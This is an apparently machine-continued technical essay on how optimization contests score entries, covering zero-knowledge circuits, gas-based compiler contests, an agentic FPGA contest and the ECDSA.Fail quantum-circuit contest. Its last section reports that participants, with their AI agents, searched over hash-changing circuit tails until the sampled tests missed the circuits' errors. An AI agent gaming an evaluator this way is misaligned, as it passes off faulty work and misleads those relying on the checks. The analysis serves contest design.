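| Blockchain circuit 1 | about 14,295 | 1,600 ms | 0.112 ms |
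| Blockchain circuit 2 | 34,815 | 3,929 ms | 0.113 ms |
| Blockchain circuit 3 | 34,890 | 3,956 ms | 0.113 ms |
| Blockchain circuit 4 | 40,920 | 4,074 ms | 0.100 ms |
| Credential status | 74,649 | 2,110 ms | 0.028 ms |
| Credential status with authentication | 86,034 | 2,207 ms | 0.026 ms |

When the constraint count fell from 34,815 to 14,295, both the count and the time fell by 59%, so the count was an accurate proxy for that change. For smaller differences in count, the time differed by a much smaller percentage. Circuit 3 has 15% fewer constraints than circuit 4 but took only 3% less time, and the credential circuit with authentication has 15% more constraints than the one without but took only 5% more time.

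The likely reason is that FFTs usually work on a number of points that is a power of two, so the prover pads each circuit up to the next one. Circuits 3 and 4 would both round up to 65,536, and both credential circuits to 131,072. If padding explains the pattern, cutting a circuit from 40,000 constraints to 33,000 saves the user very little proving time, but cutting a few hundred more, to get below 32,768, saves a lot. An organizer could check this by timing a few circuits on either side of 32,768.

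The table also shows that a constraint count can't predict how long a proof will take on unfamiliar equipment. The credential circuit with 74,649 constraints took about half as long as the blockchain circuit with 40,920. In *Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs* (2023), a laptop needed around 300 milliseconds for a circuit of about 16,000 constraints, less than a fifth of the time for the smallest circuit in the table. A Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap single-board computer, took roughly ten times as long. Counts can still be used to rank circuits against one another, but finding out whether a proof will take one second or ten requires running it.

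The choice of proof system matters even more. On the 74,649-constraint credential check, *ShadowPath* reported a median of 2.1 seconds with Groth16 and 25.6 seconds with PLONK, a factor of 12. Gabizon and colleagues, counting exponentiations, expected PLONK to need between 1.1 and 3 times as much work as Groth16, depending on how many additions a circuit has. They warned that PLONK would compare worse on circuits optimized as if additions were free, which is standard practice in R1CS. That may explain part of the twelvefold gap, although software differences could also explain much of it. In their own benchmark, Gabizon and colleagues generated PLONK proofs for circuits of over a million gates in less than 23 seconds, excluding witness generation, on a Surface Pro 6 tablet with a four-core Intel i7-8650U processor and 16 GB of memory.

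Constraint count is a decent proxy for speed if a contest's winning circuits will run on Groth16, at least for large improvements and circuits without very long sums. If they might run on any proof system, reducing the count could make them slower.

### Do fewer constraints mean faster witness generation?

The R1CS contest run by The Innovation Game (TIG) is meant to reduce a different cost, the computation needed to generate witnesses. In TIG's *ZK-Proof Circuit Optimization*, entrants receive a random polynomial and try to produce an R1CS circuit that computes it with as few constraints as possible. An entry qualifies if it beats a baseline by a set factor. TIG calls witness generation a major bottleneck and claims that smaller constraint systems "translate directly into faster witness generation".

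The contest's own example supports the claim. The polynomial is x₁⁴x₂ + x₁²x₂, and the target is at most three constraints:

```
x_1 · x_1 = v_1
v_1 · x_2 = v_2
v_2 · (v_1 + 1) = y
```

For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 5, the witness values are v₁ = 9, v₂ = 45 and y = 450. (TIG prints v₂ = 15 and y = 150, which would fail the second constraint.) Computing each term separately takes four multiplications even if the prover reuses x₁², whereas the factored form takes three, so factoring saves a multiplication as well as a constraint.

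Other ways of saving constraints don't speed up witness computation at all. In the running-sum circuit, an efficient prover does 999 additions and 1,000 multiplications whether or not the totals appear as variables. Substitution only saves it from writing down 1,000 numbers. A prover that follows the substituted constraints literally, adding up each sum from scratch, does 499,500 additions instead of 999.

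The gap is wider when a circuit checks an answer instead of computing it. Suppose a circuit needs the inverse z of a nonzero number b. Computing z as a power of b takes over 250 multiplications in BN254's field, so a circuit that did this would need over 250 constraints. Checking z takes only one constraint, b · z = 1. This cuts the count by more than 99%, but the prover still has to find z.

Nethermind's *CLAP*, a zero-knowledge circuit compiler under development, produces the witness generator separately from the constraint system. A constraint count does not include the witness generator.

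Whether witness generation is the bottleneck varies by system. For the 74,649-constraint credential circuit in *ShadowPath*, it took 26.1 milliseconds, against 2,109.5 for the Groth16 proof, so eliminating it would have saved about 1% of the total. But *Sisu* (2024), a design for passing messages between blockchains, reports 2.5 minutes of witness generation for a circuit with 25 million constraints. Proof generation could run in parallel but witness generation could not, so adding processors would increase witness generation's share of the total time. In one configuration of the digital-wallet tests, the Raspberry Pi needed more than 5 seconds for the simplest proof. The proof calculation took only around 1 second, and most of the time went into loading the code that generates the witness.

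By these figures, witness generation took about 0.35 microseconds per constraint in *ShadowPath* and 6 microseconds in *Sisu*, about 17 times as long. The machines and software differed, so part of that gap is unrelated to the circuits. Still, witness time probably can't be worked out from a constraint count without measuring.

TIG therefore seems right that witness generation can be a bottleneck, but "directly" is too strong. The score also ignores nonzero entries, which is odd because the contest produces its proofs with Spartan, whose proving time depends on them. An entrant could lower the constraint count by folding long sums into the multiplications, which would slow the proof without speeding up witness generation. To measure witness generation, it would make more sense to count the witness generator's operations or time it on a fixed machine.

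### High-degree gates and lookup tables

zk.golf avoids high-degree constraints by accepting only R1CS. A contest for Plonk-type circuits has to decide what to do about gates that compute something more complicated, because a single such gate can replace many ordinary ones.

Many hash functions designed for zero-knowledge proofs raise numbers to the fifth power. This takes three ordinary multiplication gates, for x², x⁴ and x⁵, or one custom gate. *HyperPlonk*, by Chen, Bünz and colleagues, states that with a custom gate, the prover in standard Plonk has to handle polynomials whose degree is proportional to the number of gates times the custom gate's degree.

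Suppose a circuit has 1,000 fifth powers and 4,000 other gates. If it computes the fifth powers with ordinary multiplications, it has 7,000 gates of degree at most 2, and the gate count times the maximum degree is 14,000. If it uses a custom gate for each fifth power, it has only 5,000 gates, but the maximum degree is 5 and the product is 25,000. The gate count falls by 29%, but the largest polynomials grow by 79% because their size depends on the maximum degree multiplied by the total number of gates, including the simple ones. If the circuit had only the fifth powers, the product would fall from 6,000 to 5,000.

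Chen and colleagues' proposed system removes most of this penalty. Its prover needs roughly s + d log s exponentiations for s gates with a custom gate of degree d, so the degree hardly affects this number in a large circuit. More complicated gates still require more field arithmetic. An organizer who banned high-degree gates because of the extra work they require in standard Plonk would exclude some of the best designs for this newer system.

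Their benchmarks also show how little a constraint count means across different kinds of circuit. The table includes Jellyfish, an optimized implementation of Plonk.

| Task | R1CS constraints | Plonk-type constraints | Spartan | Jellyfish | HyperPlonk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue hash | 288 | 144 | 422 ms | 40 ms | 88 ms |
| 50 private transactions | 2²⁵ (33.6 million) | 2²⁰ (1.05 million) | 39 min | 110 s | 38.2 s |

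For the hash, the Plonk-type circuit has half as many constraints as the R1CS circuit, but Jellyfish is over ten times as fast as Spartan. For the transactions, the Plonk-type circuit has 32 times fewer constraints, and Jellyfish is 21 times as fast as Spartan, while HyperPlonk is 61 times as fast. Jellyfish is therefore slower than HyperPlonk on the transactions, although it is faster on the hash. If a contest ranked R1CS and Plonk-type entries on one leaderboard by constraint count, the ranking would mostly reflect differences in what each system counts as a constraint.

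Lookups can also hide some of the prover's work. One lookup in a table of the numbers from 0 to 255 can replace all the bit checks an R1CS circuit needs to show that a number is a byte. But in the method that Chen and colleagues adapt, the table and the circuit must have the same number of rows, so a large table forces a small circuit to be padded. If an entrant uses a table of all 16-bit numbers in a circuit with 1,000 gates, the prover has to work with at least 65,536 rows. A score that counted only gates would miss nearly all of them. The organizer can avoid this by scoring the padded size of the whole circuit, including the table.

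### LowMC and the price of free additions

Cryptographers have learned what can happen when a field optimizes multiplications and ignores additions. *Ciphers for MPC and FHE* (Albrecht, Rechberger and colleagues, 2015) introduced LowMC, a family of ciphers for use inside other cryptographic protocols, including some zero-knowledge proofs. These protocols work on circuits of AND gates, which multiply single bits, and XOR gates, which add them. In secure multi-party computation, for example, where several parties compute something together without revealing their data to one another, each AND gate requires communication and an XOR gate doesn't. AND gates took so much more work that people called XOR gates "free".

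The cipher LowMC is designed to minimize the number of AND gates. AES-128, the standard cipher, uses 5,440 ANDs to encrypt a 128-bit block, or 42.5 per bit. A version of LowMC with comparable security encrypts a 256-bit block with 2,268 ANDs, or 8.86 per bit. To stay secure with so few ANDs, it mixes the bits thoroughly by multiplying the block by a random 256 × 256 matrix of zeros and ones in each of its 12 rounds.

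About half the entries in a random matrix are ones, so each output bit is the sum of about 128 input bits. Computing these sums directly takes around 32,500 XORs per round and 390,000 in all, or about 170 for every AND. As in the running-sum circuit, the entrant removes counted operations but makes the uncounted sums much longer.

Albrecht and colleagues reported that LowMC improved computation and communication by up to five times over AES-128 when encrypting larger amounts of data. The paper's abstract also reports cases in which the "free" XORs had become a bottleneck. Counting ANDs had been a fair way to compare ciphers when ANDs accounted for most of the computation and communication, but LowMC had so few ANDs that this was no longer true.

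LowMC went on to become part of Picnic, a digital signature scheme submitted to the US standards agency NIST, where the matrix multiplications were a burden. By 2019, cryptographers had found a way to rewrite the cipher's linear layers without changing what it computes or adding any ANDs. If n is the block size, r the number of rounds and s the number of bits that go through the nonlinear step in each round, the rewriting reduces the matrices from r · n² bits to about

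```
r · n² − (r − 1)(n − s)²
```

For a 128-bit block with 20 rounds and 30 nonlinear bits per round, that is a reduction from 327,680 bits to about 145,000. In practice, running time and memory use typically improved by a factor of 2 to 40. The AND count did not change, so a contest that ranked ciphers by ANDs would have given this work no credit.

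## Combining several costs and setting their weights

A contest that ranked ciphers by ANDs and XORs together would have given the LowMC rewriting some credit, but its organizer would first have had to decide how many XORs one AND is worth. Every formula that combines two costs sets such an exchange rate, even if the organizer never thought about it.

### The exchange rate in a sum, a product and a cap

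If a score S depends on two costs, a and b, the exchange rate is how many units of b an entrant can add for each unit of a removed without changing the score. For small changes it is

```
(∂S/∂a) / (∂S/∂b)
```

In a weighted sum, S = w₁a + w₂b, one unit of a always counts as much as w₁/w₂ units of b. The plain sum that Dell'Immagine and Hall-Andersen chose for zk.golf gives allocations and constraints equal weight. The proof system Groth16 needs about six times as much work for a constraint as for an allocated variable, so the circuit with the better score can take more work to prove. A trick that removes two allocations and adds one constraint improves the zk.golf score by 1 but adds four exponentiations to the Groth16 proof. A trick that removes one constraint and adds three allocations saves three exponentiations but worsens the score by 2, so contestants have no reason to submit it.

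A product, S = ab, has the rate b/a, which changes from one entry to the next. ECDSA.Fail uses a product, S = Q × T, where Q is the largest number of qubits a circuit has in use at once and T is the average number of Toffoli gates it executes. For a circuit with 1,151 qubits and 1,299,453 gates, one qubit is worth

```
T / Q = 1,299,453 / 1,151 ≈ 1,129 gates
```

For the contest's starting circuit, with 2,715 qubits and 3,960,753 gates, removing one qubit lowered the score about as much as removing 1,459 gates. That rate changes with the circuit, but when the score is a product, cutting either cost by 1% always lowers it by 1%.

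Products are convenient for costs in unrelated units because changing a unit doesn't change the ranking. Counting gates in thousands would divide every ECDSA.Fail score by 1,000. If the score were instead the sum of qubits and gates, Q + T, one qubit would count as much as one gate, and an entrant could improve their score by doubling the qubits to save 0.1% of the gates. An organizer who wants qubits to matter more in a product can raise Q to a power k, which makes one qubit count as much as k · T/Q gates.

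A product of costs is 0 whenever one of them is 0, however large the others are. The packed byte comparison described earlier creates no new variables, so its constraints times allocations would be 0, the same as for the clumsy version with 31 constraints. A product can also hide a real difference between designs. All the designs in the earlier example satisfied xy = 1,000,000, so a product would have ranked them equal, although their intended costs ran from 2,000 to 100,010. A plain sum would have ranked the best one first.

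A cap makes a cost free up to a limit and forbids anything beyond it. If a contest allows ten seconds for witness generation, an entrant whose circuit takes one second loses nothing by using nine more to save a single constraint. A softer version charges only for the excess over a threshold B:

```
S = a + w · max(0, b − B)
```

Below the cap B, the second cost still has no effect on the score. Caps suit resources that users don't care about until they run out, such as a phone's memory. They are a poor choice for running time when every second matters to users, because entrants will tend to use all the time the cap allows.

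### 171 more qubits for 332,069 fewer gates

Entrants in the ECDSA.Fail contest design a quantum circuit that adds two points on the elliptic curve used by Bitcoin, a step that Shor's algorithm repeats many times when it attacks a key. The score is the number of qubits, Q, multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates, T, and entrants try to minimize it. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *ECDSA.Fail*, report that entrants had cut the score by 86.1% by 26 July 2026, from about 10.75 billion to 1.496 billion. The researchers justify the product as an approximation to spacetime volume, in which qubits are the space and Toffoli gates stand in for the time. The score ignores how many gates can run in parallel, so two circuits with the same Q and T tie even if one would finish much sooner.

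A later design illustrates the exchange rate between qubits and gates. Adding points requires a division modulo a prime. The circuit does this with a version of Euclid's algorithm and stores a record of the steps so that it can replay and undo them. The older design compared two large numbers at each step and sometimes swapped them. The new one uses their lowest two bits to select each operation and updates the numbers in strict alternation. Its record takes 704 qubits instead of 609, but replaying each step takes fewer gates.

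| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qubits | 1,150 | 1,321 | +14.9% |
| Toffoli gates | 1,284,776 | 952,707 | −25.8% |
| Score, Q × T | 1,477,492,400 | 1,258,525,947 | −14.8% |

At 1,321 qubits, the new design had to use fewer than about 1,118,465 gates to beat the old score, which meant saving 973 gates for each added qubit. It saved 1,942 per added qubit, about twice the required number.

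Whether the new design is better depends on how scarce qubits are on the machine that runs it. If the organizers had scored Q² × T, the new design would still have won, but by only 2%. With Q³ × T, its score would have been 12% worse than the old design's. The ranking flips at an exponent on Q of about 2.16, and the circuits alone don't determine which exponent is right.

ECDSA.Fail also has separate tracks for the fewest qubits and the fewest gates. The table lists the Pareto frontier on 26 July, which is the set of circuits that no other entry beat on one cost without being worse on the other. The last column shows the additional gates per qubit saved, compared with the row above.

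| Qubits | Toffoli gates | Q × T, in billions | Gates added per qubit saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,158 | 1,292,651 | 1.497 | |
| 1,151 | 1,299,453 | 1.496 | 972 |
| 1,133 | 1,460,511 | 1.655 | 8,948 |
| 980 | 28,847,321 | 28.3 | 179,000 |
| 948 | 54,781,961 | 51.9 | 810,000 |
| 828 | 448,102,916 | 371 | 3.3 million |
| 826 | 479,337,428 | 396 | 15.6 million |
| 825 | 489,161,900 | 404 | 9.8 million |

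The product is lowest at 1,151 qubits because removing more qubits adds more than about 1,129 gates for each one removed, which is the break-even rate. Scoring by the product alone would have hidden the rest of the table. The 825-qubit circuit needs about 489 million gates and scores 270 times worse than the winner, so nobody chasing the headline score would have built it. One step on the way to it, from 947 qubits to 851, made the product almost seven times worse. An entrant later reached 813 qubits. But someone whose machine can spare only 1,000 qubits for this circuit can't run the winner, and for them the 980-qubit circuit is the best in the table.

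Long and colleagues caution that neighboring rows come from different families of circuits, so the last column doesn't measure the tradeoff of removing one more qubit from a given design. The wide gap between 1,133 and 980 qubits may mean only that nobody has found a good hybrid. They also say the tracks protected designs that a single score would have suppressed, because some new architectures have to get worse before they improve.

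### Solidus and prices that somebody pays

An organizer can avoid inventing weights if users already pay for the costs in one currency. In *Optimized Groth16 verifier contract for BCH (Verifier.cash initiative)*, the organizer scores bytes because users pay transaction fees by the byte. One 95 KB verification cost about $0.22. At the same fee per byte, the later record of 35,143 bytes would cost about $0.08.

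Solidus has two costs, since a contract's owner pays gas once to deploy it and its users pay gas each time they call it. Paradigm's *How it works* defines the score as the total gas to deploy a set of contracts and run a fixed list of transactions on them. Deployment includes Ethereum's actual charge of 200 gas for each byte of code, so making a program longer to run faster improves the score only if it saves more gas on the transactions than it adds to deployment.

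Say an optimization adds 50 bytes to a contract and saves 40 gas on every call. The bytes add 10,000 gas at deployment, so the change pays for itself after 250 calls. If the test suite makes 100 calls per deployment, the change worsens the score and entrants will leave it out. Yet on a popular contract with a million calls, it would save 40 million gas. For N calls per deployment, the exchange rate is

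```
1 byte of code = 200 / N gas per call
```

Ethereum sets the 200, but Paradigm sets N. Paradigm fixes the mix of calls for each season and compares this choice to the standard Solidity compiler's setting for how often the code is expected to run. The gas charges are real, but the mix of calls is Paradigm's guess at how people use contracts. The total also gives more weight to contracts that use more gas. A 1% saving on a contract that uses ten million gas counts as much as a 10% saving on one that uses a million.

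A penalty also can't fully replace a hard limit. Paradigm flags contracts above 24,576 bytes, the maximum that Ethereum adopted in 2016, but doesn't disqualify them, because the score already penalizes each byte. A compiler could therefore improve its score by producing a contract too large to deploy under that limit, if the savings on calls were big enough.

In Paradigm's list, records 1, 2 and 3 each started from the original compiler, which used 90,698,381 gas. They cut that to 88,787,921, 72,131,710 and 70,355,211 respectively, so two entrants separately saved more than a fifth of the gas. The next ten records all built on earlier ones and together cut gas by another 13.6%, to 60,779,473 on 30 July 2026.

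Record 13 beat the previous record by just 0.16%. A new record has to beat the old one by at least 0.1%, which at this level is about 61,000 gas, or the deployment charge for about 300 bytes of code. An entrant with a smaller saving has to combine it with others to set a record.

### Charging for the optimizer

Most contests ignore how much computation an entrant used to find the winning artifact. Xilinx's *Agentic FPGA Backend Optimization Competition* (2026) describes a contest, held for the FPL 2026 conference, that counts part of that computation in the score. An FPGA is a chip whose logic engineers can rewire after manufacture. Teams submit a program, usually an AI agent, that takes a finished FPGA design and returns an equivalent one that can run at a higher clock frequency. The organizers run each program on designs the teams haven't seen.

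Xilinx's *Scoring Criteria* gives the formula for each design, where higher is better:

```
score = α − 0.1·α·β − 0.1·α·γ = α · (1 − 0.1β − 0.1γ)
```

Here α is the frequency gain in megahertz, β is the dollars the agent spent on language models, and γ is its running time in hours. Each dollar and each hour subtracts 10% of the gain from the score. An agent that gains 50 MHz after spending $0.25 and running for 20 minutes scores 47.083.

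The formula penalizes a dollar of model use and an hour of waiting equally, and the penalty in megahertz grows with the agent's gain. According to Xilinx's *Benchmark Details*, the organizers' own example agent gained 105.11 MHz on one small processor and 2.53 MHz on a much larger one. Spending a dollar would have lowered its score by 10.5 MHz on the small processor and 0.25 MHz on the large one. Scaling the penalty to the gain is sensible, since a fixed penalty of 5 MHz per dollar would have wiped out the gain on the large processor and barely mattered on the small one. But an agent that has gained nothing incurs no penalty, so it has no reason to give up on a hopeless design. The example agent ran for the full hour on one of the largest designs without any gain.

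The penalties for using time and money are also mild. Xilinx limits each run to an hour and gives each team at least $1 per design. An agent that used a full hour and a dollar on every design would keep 80% of its gains, so it would outscore a hypothetical agent that used neither if its gains were more than 25% larger.

Measurements from outside the contest suggest how the formula would score real agents. In *PACT*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two agents that use the same language model on 35 designs, including some from the contest. PACT chooses from a fixed set of checked operations, while the other agent, based on OpenAI's Codex, uses the same tools freely.

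| | PACT | Codex agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average model cost per design | $0.16 | $3.81 |
| Average running time | 2,140 s | 1,524 s |
| Share of the gain left after charges | 92.5% | 57.7% |
| Average frequency gain before charges | 22.30% | 9.78% |

At these averages, the Codex agent would have needed a gain 60% larger than PACT's to tie. Its gain was less than half of PACT's, so PACT would have won at almost any charge per dollar. The result is closer when PACT is compared with a version that uses fixed rules instead of the language model. On eight designs kept out of development, the rules gained 5.54% and the model gained 5.70%, which is 2.9% more. If the model cost its usual $0.16, a charge of 10% per dollar would reduce its gain by 1.6%, so it would have been just about worth using. At 20% per dollar, the reduction would be 3.2%, which is more than the model's advantage over the rules.

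Xilinx's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that teams don't have to use a language model, so β can be zero. Teams can also spend as much as they like before the run, because β doesn't include preparation. Xilinx's *Optimization Example* encourages them to prepare optimizations in advance, with AI coding agents if they wish, so that the model only has to choose among them during the run. Leaving out preparation is reasonable if engineers will reuse the optimizations on thousands of designs, but it means the score doesn't measure what it took to develop the winning agent.

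Xilinx ranks the teams by their score on each design, then averages each team's ranks. This stops a few designs with large gains from deciding the contest, but it also makes winning a design by 0.1 MHz count as much as winning by 50 MHz. The result can also depend on teams that have no chance of winning. Suppose team A beats team B on two designs out of three. If only those two compete, A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Now two weaker teams join, coming last on the first two designs but finishing between B and A on the third. A's average rises to 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B wins, although neither team's scores have changed.

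### Setting weights from measurements

Where there are no market prices to use as weights, an organizer can measure the weights. Nethermind's Lin Oshitani did this for Ethereum blocks, where the intended cost is the time a prover needs to produce a zero-knowledge proof that the block ran correctly. Oshitani measured how much proving time each type of instruction in a block, known as an opcode, adds.

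Earlier benchmarks had filled a block with one instruction in a loop. That works for instructions that dominate the proving time, but for a quick one it mostly measures the loop around it. Oshitani, in *Measuring Per-Opcode Proving Time*, instead built four to seven blocks for each instruction that differed only in how often the instruction ran. For addition, every block put 20 numbers on the stack and removed 10, and it performed 0, 3, 5 or 10 additions in between. He then fitted a straight line:

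```
proving time = k · gas + c
```

The constant c is the proving time for everything the blocks have in common, and the slope k is the proving time added by each unit of gas. For addition, k was 3.78 microseconds per unit of gas on the SP1 prover with four graphics cards.

A circuit organizer can do the same with constraints, allocations and nonzero matrix entries. Invented but plausible measurements for Groth16 might look like this:

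| Added to a test circuit | Additional proving time | Weight, with an allocation as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 constraints | 900 ms | 6 |
| 10,000 allocations | 150 ms | 1 |
| 1,000,000 nonzero entries | 75 ms | 0.005 |

Even a weight of 0.005 per nonzero entry can change which version of a circuit wins. With these weights, the circuit with 1,000 running sums scores about 14,035 when written plainly, 9,513 with all the totals substituted, and 7,744 with every tenth total stored. Full substitution won under the plain sum, but storing every tenth total now wins, and most Groth16 users would prefer that compromise.

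Earlier contest entries often can't determine the weights, because the counts tend to rise and fall together in real entries. All three versions of the running-sum circuit, for example, have exactly as many allocations as constraints, so weights of 6 and 1 fit them exactly as well as weights of 1 and 6, or 3.5 and 3.5. Choosing between these weights requires test circuits that change one count while holding the others fixed.

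After fitting the formula, the organizer should check the residuals, the differences between measured and predicted times, especially for extreme circuits. Even if the average fit is good, entrants will seek out the circuits whose times the formula underestimates most. The organizer can look for such circuits by building some deliberately lopsided ones, for example one with few constraints and enormous sums, and another with thousands of variables that hardly appear in any constraint. If the prediction is 30% too low for one of them, an entrant can get roughly that reduction by imitating it.

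The organizer will need to review the weights once the leading circuits are much smaller than the test circuits, because fixed overhead such as loading the key file can then dominate the total. The organizer can repeat the measurements on circuits similar to the current leaders and publish new weights for the next season. Changing the weights mid-season would penalize people who optimized for the announced ones. Old entries are easy to rescore if the organizer kept their separate counts and not just their totals.

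### When the price list is wrong

Ethereum's gas system is a set of weights. It assigns each instruction an amount of gas, adds up the amounts and limits the total per block, so that no block takes the network's computers too long to process. The network uses gas as a proxy for computational work, although gas is the real cost for anyone paying for a transaction.

In September and October 2016, attackers exploited a proxy like this by flooding Ethereum with transactions built from underpriced instructions. One of these instructions looked up the size of another contract's code for 20 gas, although a computer might have to read the answer from disk. The transactions stayed within the gas limit but still slowed the network. In October, Ethereum raised the charge for that instruction to 700 gas, and the charge for reading a stored value from 50 to 200. In November, it raised the charge for exponentiation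 from 10 to 50 gas for each byte of the exponent.

A compiler contest held that summer would have rewarded choices that the new prices made wasteful. If a program could either recompute a value for 120 gas or read a stored copy for 50, reading was the better choice until the prices changed in October. Solidus's records also depend on today's price list.

The same problem arises with proving, because gas prices don't account for proving time. Oshitani examines "prover-killer" blocks, which an attacker fills with the instructions that take longest to prove per unit of gas. He found that many cryptographic operations and several division and remainder instructions were slow to prove for the gas they use, while log writes and contract creation were fast to prove. He suggests multiplying each instruction's gas by a measured factor and limiting the total of these adjusted values in each block.

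Counting cycles, the steps that the proving system itself executes, can also mislead, because a cycle takes longer for some instructions than for others. For any single instruction, proving time grew almost exactly in line with cycles. But on SP1, a cycle took about 930 nanoseconds for one elliptic-curve operation and 63 nanoseconds for the instruction that removes a number from the stack. In a contest scored by cycles, an entrant who replaced 14 of the quick cycles with one of the slow ones would cut the cycle count for that part of the program by 93% but make it 5% slower to prove.

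The measured costs also vary between provers. On RISC0, another prover, the hash function Keccak-256 took about 12 times as long to prove as on SP1, while SHA-256 took about a tenth as long. A list calibrated on one prover would be a poor guide to choosing a hash function on the other. Oshitani also tested each instruction with fixed inputs. He notes that other inputs may give different results, and an attacker or contest entrant would look for those inputs.

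### One score, a frontier or separate categories

A single score is the easiest design to run because it produces one winner and lets an AI agent working overnight check whether its latest change helped. It is also the right choice when users share the same exchange rate between the costs, as people paying gas on the same network do.

A single weighted score can hide large changes in the individual costs. In *VPR-Evolve*, Wu, Jafri and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rewrite a program that lays out designs on FPGAs, using a weighted score for circuit delay, wire length and the program's own running time. On five test circuits, the score improved by at most 2.7%, although the largest reductions were 9.8% in delay, 18.1% in wire length and 79.3% in running time. If the score had weighted the three costs equally, each relative to its starting value, a 79.3% cut in running time alone would have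 improved it by 26%. So either running time had a small weight or other costs rose when it fell. Someone who cared mainly about running time couldn't learn of the 79.3% reduction from the score alone.

A Pareto frontier needs no weights, and it keeps some entries that no weighted sum would put first. In the ECDSA.Fail table, a qubit would have to be worth more than 15.6 million gates for the 826-qubit circuit to beat the 828-qubit one, and less than 9.8 million for it to beat the 825-qubit one. No rate satisfies both conditions, but the 826-qubit circuit is still the best in the table for a machine with room for exactly 826 qubits.

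Frontiers become crowded as the number of costs grows. If 100 entries had random, unrelated costs, about 5 of them would be on the frontier with two costs, 14 with three and 28 with four. Paying a prize for every point on the frontier would also encourage entrants to fill the gaps with trivial variations. A frontier is manageable with two costs and a minimum improvement for new points, but with five costs it would include so many of the entries that it would do little to distinguish them.

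One compromise is to have separate categories, each with its own winner and its own rules about which costs matter. Verifier.cash has three: one for programs that ignore the network's limits on computation and contract size, one for programs that ignore only the standard limit on transaction size, and one for programs that respect every limit. This lets people explore what would be possible after an upgrade without pushing usable programs off the leaderboard.

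When a category leaves a cost unlimited, entrants exploit it. In the category without limits, an entrant known as Toorik shrank the verifier to 4.6 KB, but its computation rose to 5 billion units. The organizer responded by adding a Pareto frontier of size against computation to the site. The frontier also corrected a misleading comparison. The best program that fitted the network's limits was then about 52 times as large as Toorik's, which made splitting a program into pieces look extremely wasteful. But it was only 3.6 times as large as a 67 KB program that used a similar amount of computation.

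For most contests with two important costs, the best arrangement is probably the one ECDSA.Fail ended up with, a headline score for the competition and a Pareto frontier for everyone else. The frontier adds almost no work because the checker has to compute the separate costs anyway. Anyone who disagrees with the organizer's weights can apply their own to the published entries, but those entries won't include designs that the headline score discouraged entrants from trying.

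## When entries are tested on samples instead of proved

ECDSA.Fail, a contest that the blockchain company Eigen Labs opened in late May 2026, reports exact gate counts for its circuits, but nobody has proved that the circuits are correct. The contest's evaluator runs each circuit on 9,024 inputs and accepts it if it fails on none of them. Within eight weeks of the opening, more than 100 people and their AI agents had made over 400 accepted improvements. Part of their 86.1% cut in the score came from circuits that don't always work, and they found a way to influence which inputs the evaluator would use.

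### The task and the test

Bitcoin's elliptic curve consists of the pairs (x, y) with y² = x³ + 7, where x and y are whole numbers modulo a 256-bit prime. Adding a known point A to a point R gives a point (x′, y′):

```
λ  = (y_R − y_A) / (x_R − x_A)
x′ = λ² − x_R − x_A
y′ = λ · (x_A − x′) − y_A
```

The circuit holds R in 512 qubits and overwrites it with the sum. The division is by far the hardest part. One participant measured it at about 88% of the Toffoli gates a circuit executed.

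A quantum circuit can't just discard its intermediate results, because anything left over stays correlated with the answer and spoils the interference that Shor's algorithm relies on. So for each input it tests, the evaluator checks that the output is the right point, that every scratch qubit is back at zero, and that the circuit has left no stray phase, such as a flipped sign, which wouldn't show in the output. An ordinary computer can run these checks because the contest allows only operations that turn one definite input into one definite output. But the curve has about 2²⁵⁶ points, so nobody can test them all.

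The test comes from *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), where it served a different purpose. The team had designed circuits for attacking this kind of cryptography and didn't want to publish them, so they published a zero-knowledge proof that the circuits had passed 9,024 tests. Nobody would have trusted inputs the team had picked, so they derived the inputs from a hash of the circuit. Changing a single gate changes the hash and produces an unrelated set of inputs.

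Taking the test inputs from the hash looks ideal for a contest, because nobody knows them until the circuit is finished. If the 9,024 inputs were a fixed public list, an entrant could delete every gate that those inputs don't need, and the circuit would pass even if it failed on much of the curve. With the hash, the organizer also has no test set to keep secret, and anyone can repeat the check.

Babbush and colleagues set out to show only that each circuit was right on at least 99% of inputs. They reasoned that if 1% of the points in the superposition end up in the wrong place, Shor's algorithm fails at most 1% of the time. An attacker can check a recovered key against the public one and run the algorithm again if the key is wrong.

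### Searching for a test the circuit can pass

Designers can save gates when occasional errors are allowed. Suppose a circuit compares two random 256-bit numbers using only their top 12 bits. Those bits match once in 4,096 times, and the circuit's answer is then wrong half the time. This comparison is less than a twentieth as long as a full one and fails on about 1 input in 8,000.

Entrants made many cuts like this. A circuit divides by repeating a step of Euclid's algorithm a fixed number of times, but some inputs need more steps than others. Long and colleagues tested one design on ten million inputs. It failed to finish on about 1 input in 3,500 with 258 steps, and on about 1 in 35,000 with 261 steps.

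A circuit with enough of these cuts will almost always fail the test. If it goes wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, each random input is fine with probability 1 − ε, and all 9,024 are fine with probability

```
(1 − ε)^9024
```

The leading circuit of 26 July failed on 0.192% of 100,000 independent inputs. A typical set of 9,024 inputs would contain about 17 failures, and the chance that a set contains none is 0.99808^9024, or about 1 in 34 million.

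But entrants could draw as many sets as they liked. Their circuits ended with a tail of 48 pairs of operations, each of which flipped a qubit and flipped it back. For each pair, the entrant could choose between two qubits. The choice had no effect on what the circuit computed or on its qubit and Toffoli counts, but it changed the hash. That made 2⁴⁸ possible tails, or about 280 trillion, each with its own test set. Entrants tried tails on their own machines until one produced 9,024 inputs on which the circuit never failed, and submitted that version.

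One participant reported finding a clean set about once in 50 million tails. Those odds correspond to an error rate of 0.196%, close to the measured 0.192%. The table uses the speed and price of the participant's best-value graphics card, which tried about 1,750 tails a second and rented for $0.46 an hour.

| True error rate | Expected failures in 9,024 inputs | Chance that a set is clean | Cost of finding one |
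|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.9 | 41% | Nothing |
| 0.05% | 4.5 | 1 in 91 | Nothing |
| 0.1% | 9.0 | 1 in 8,300 | Under a cent |
| 0.192% | 17.3 | 1 in 34 million | $2.50 |
| 0.3% | 27.1 | 1 in 600 billion | $43,000 |
| 1% | 90.2 | 1 in 2¹³¹ | Out of reach |

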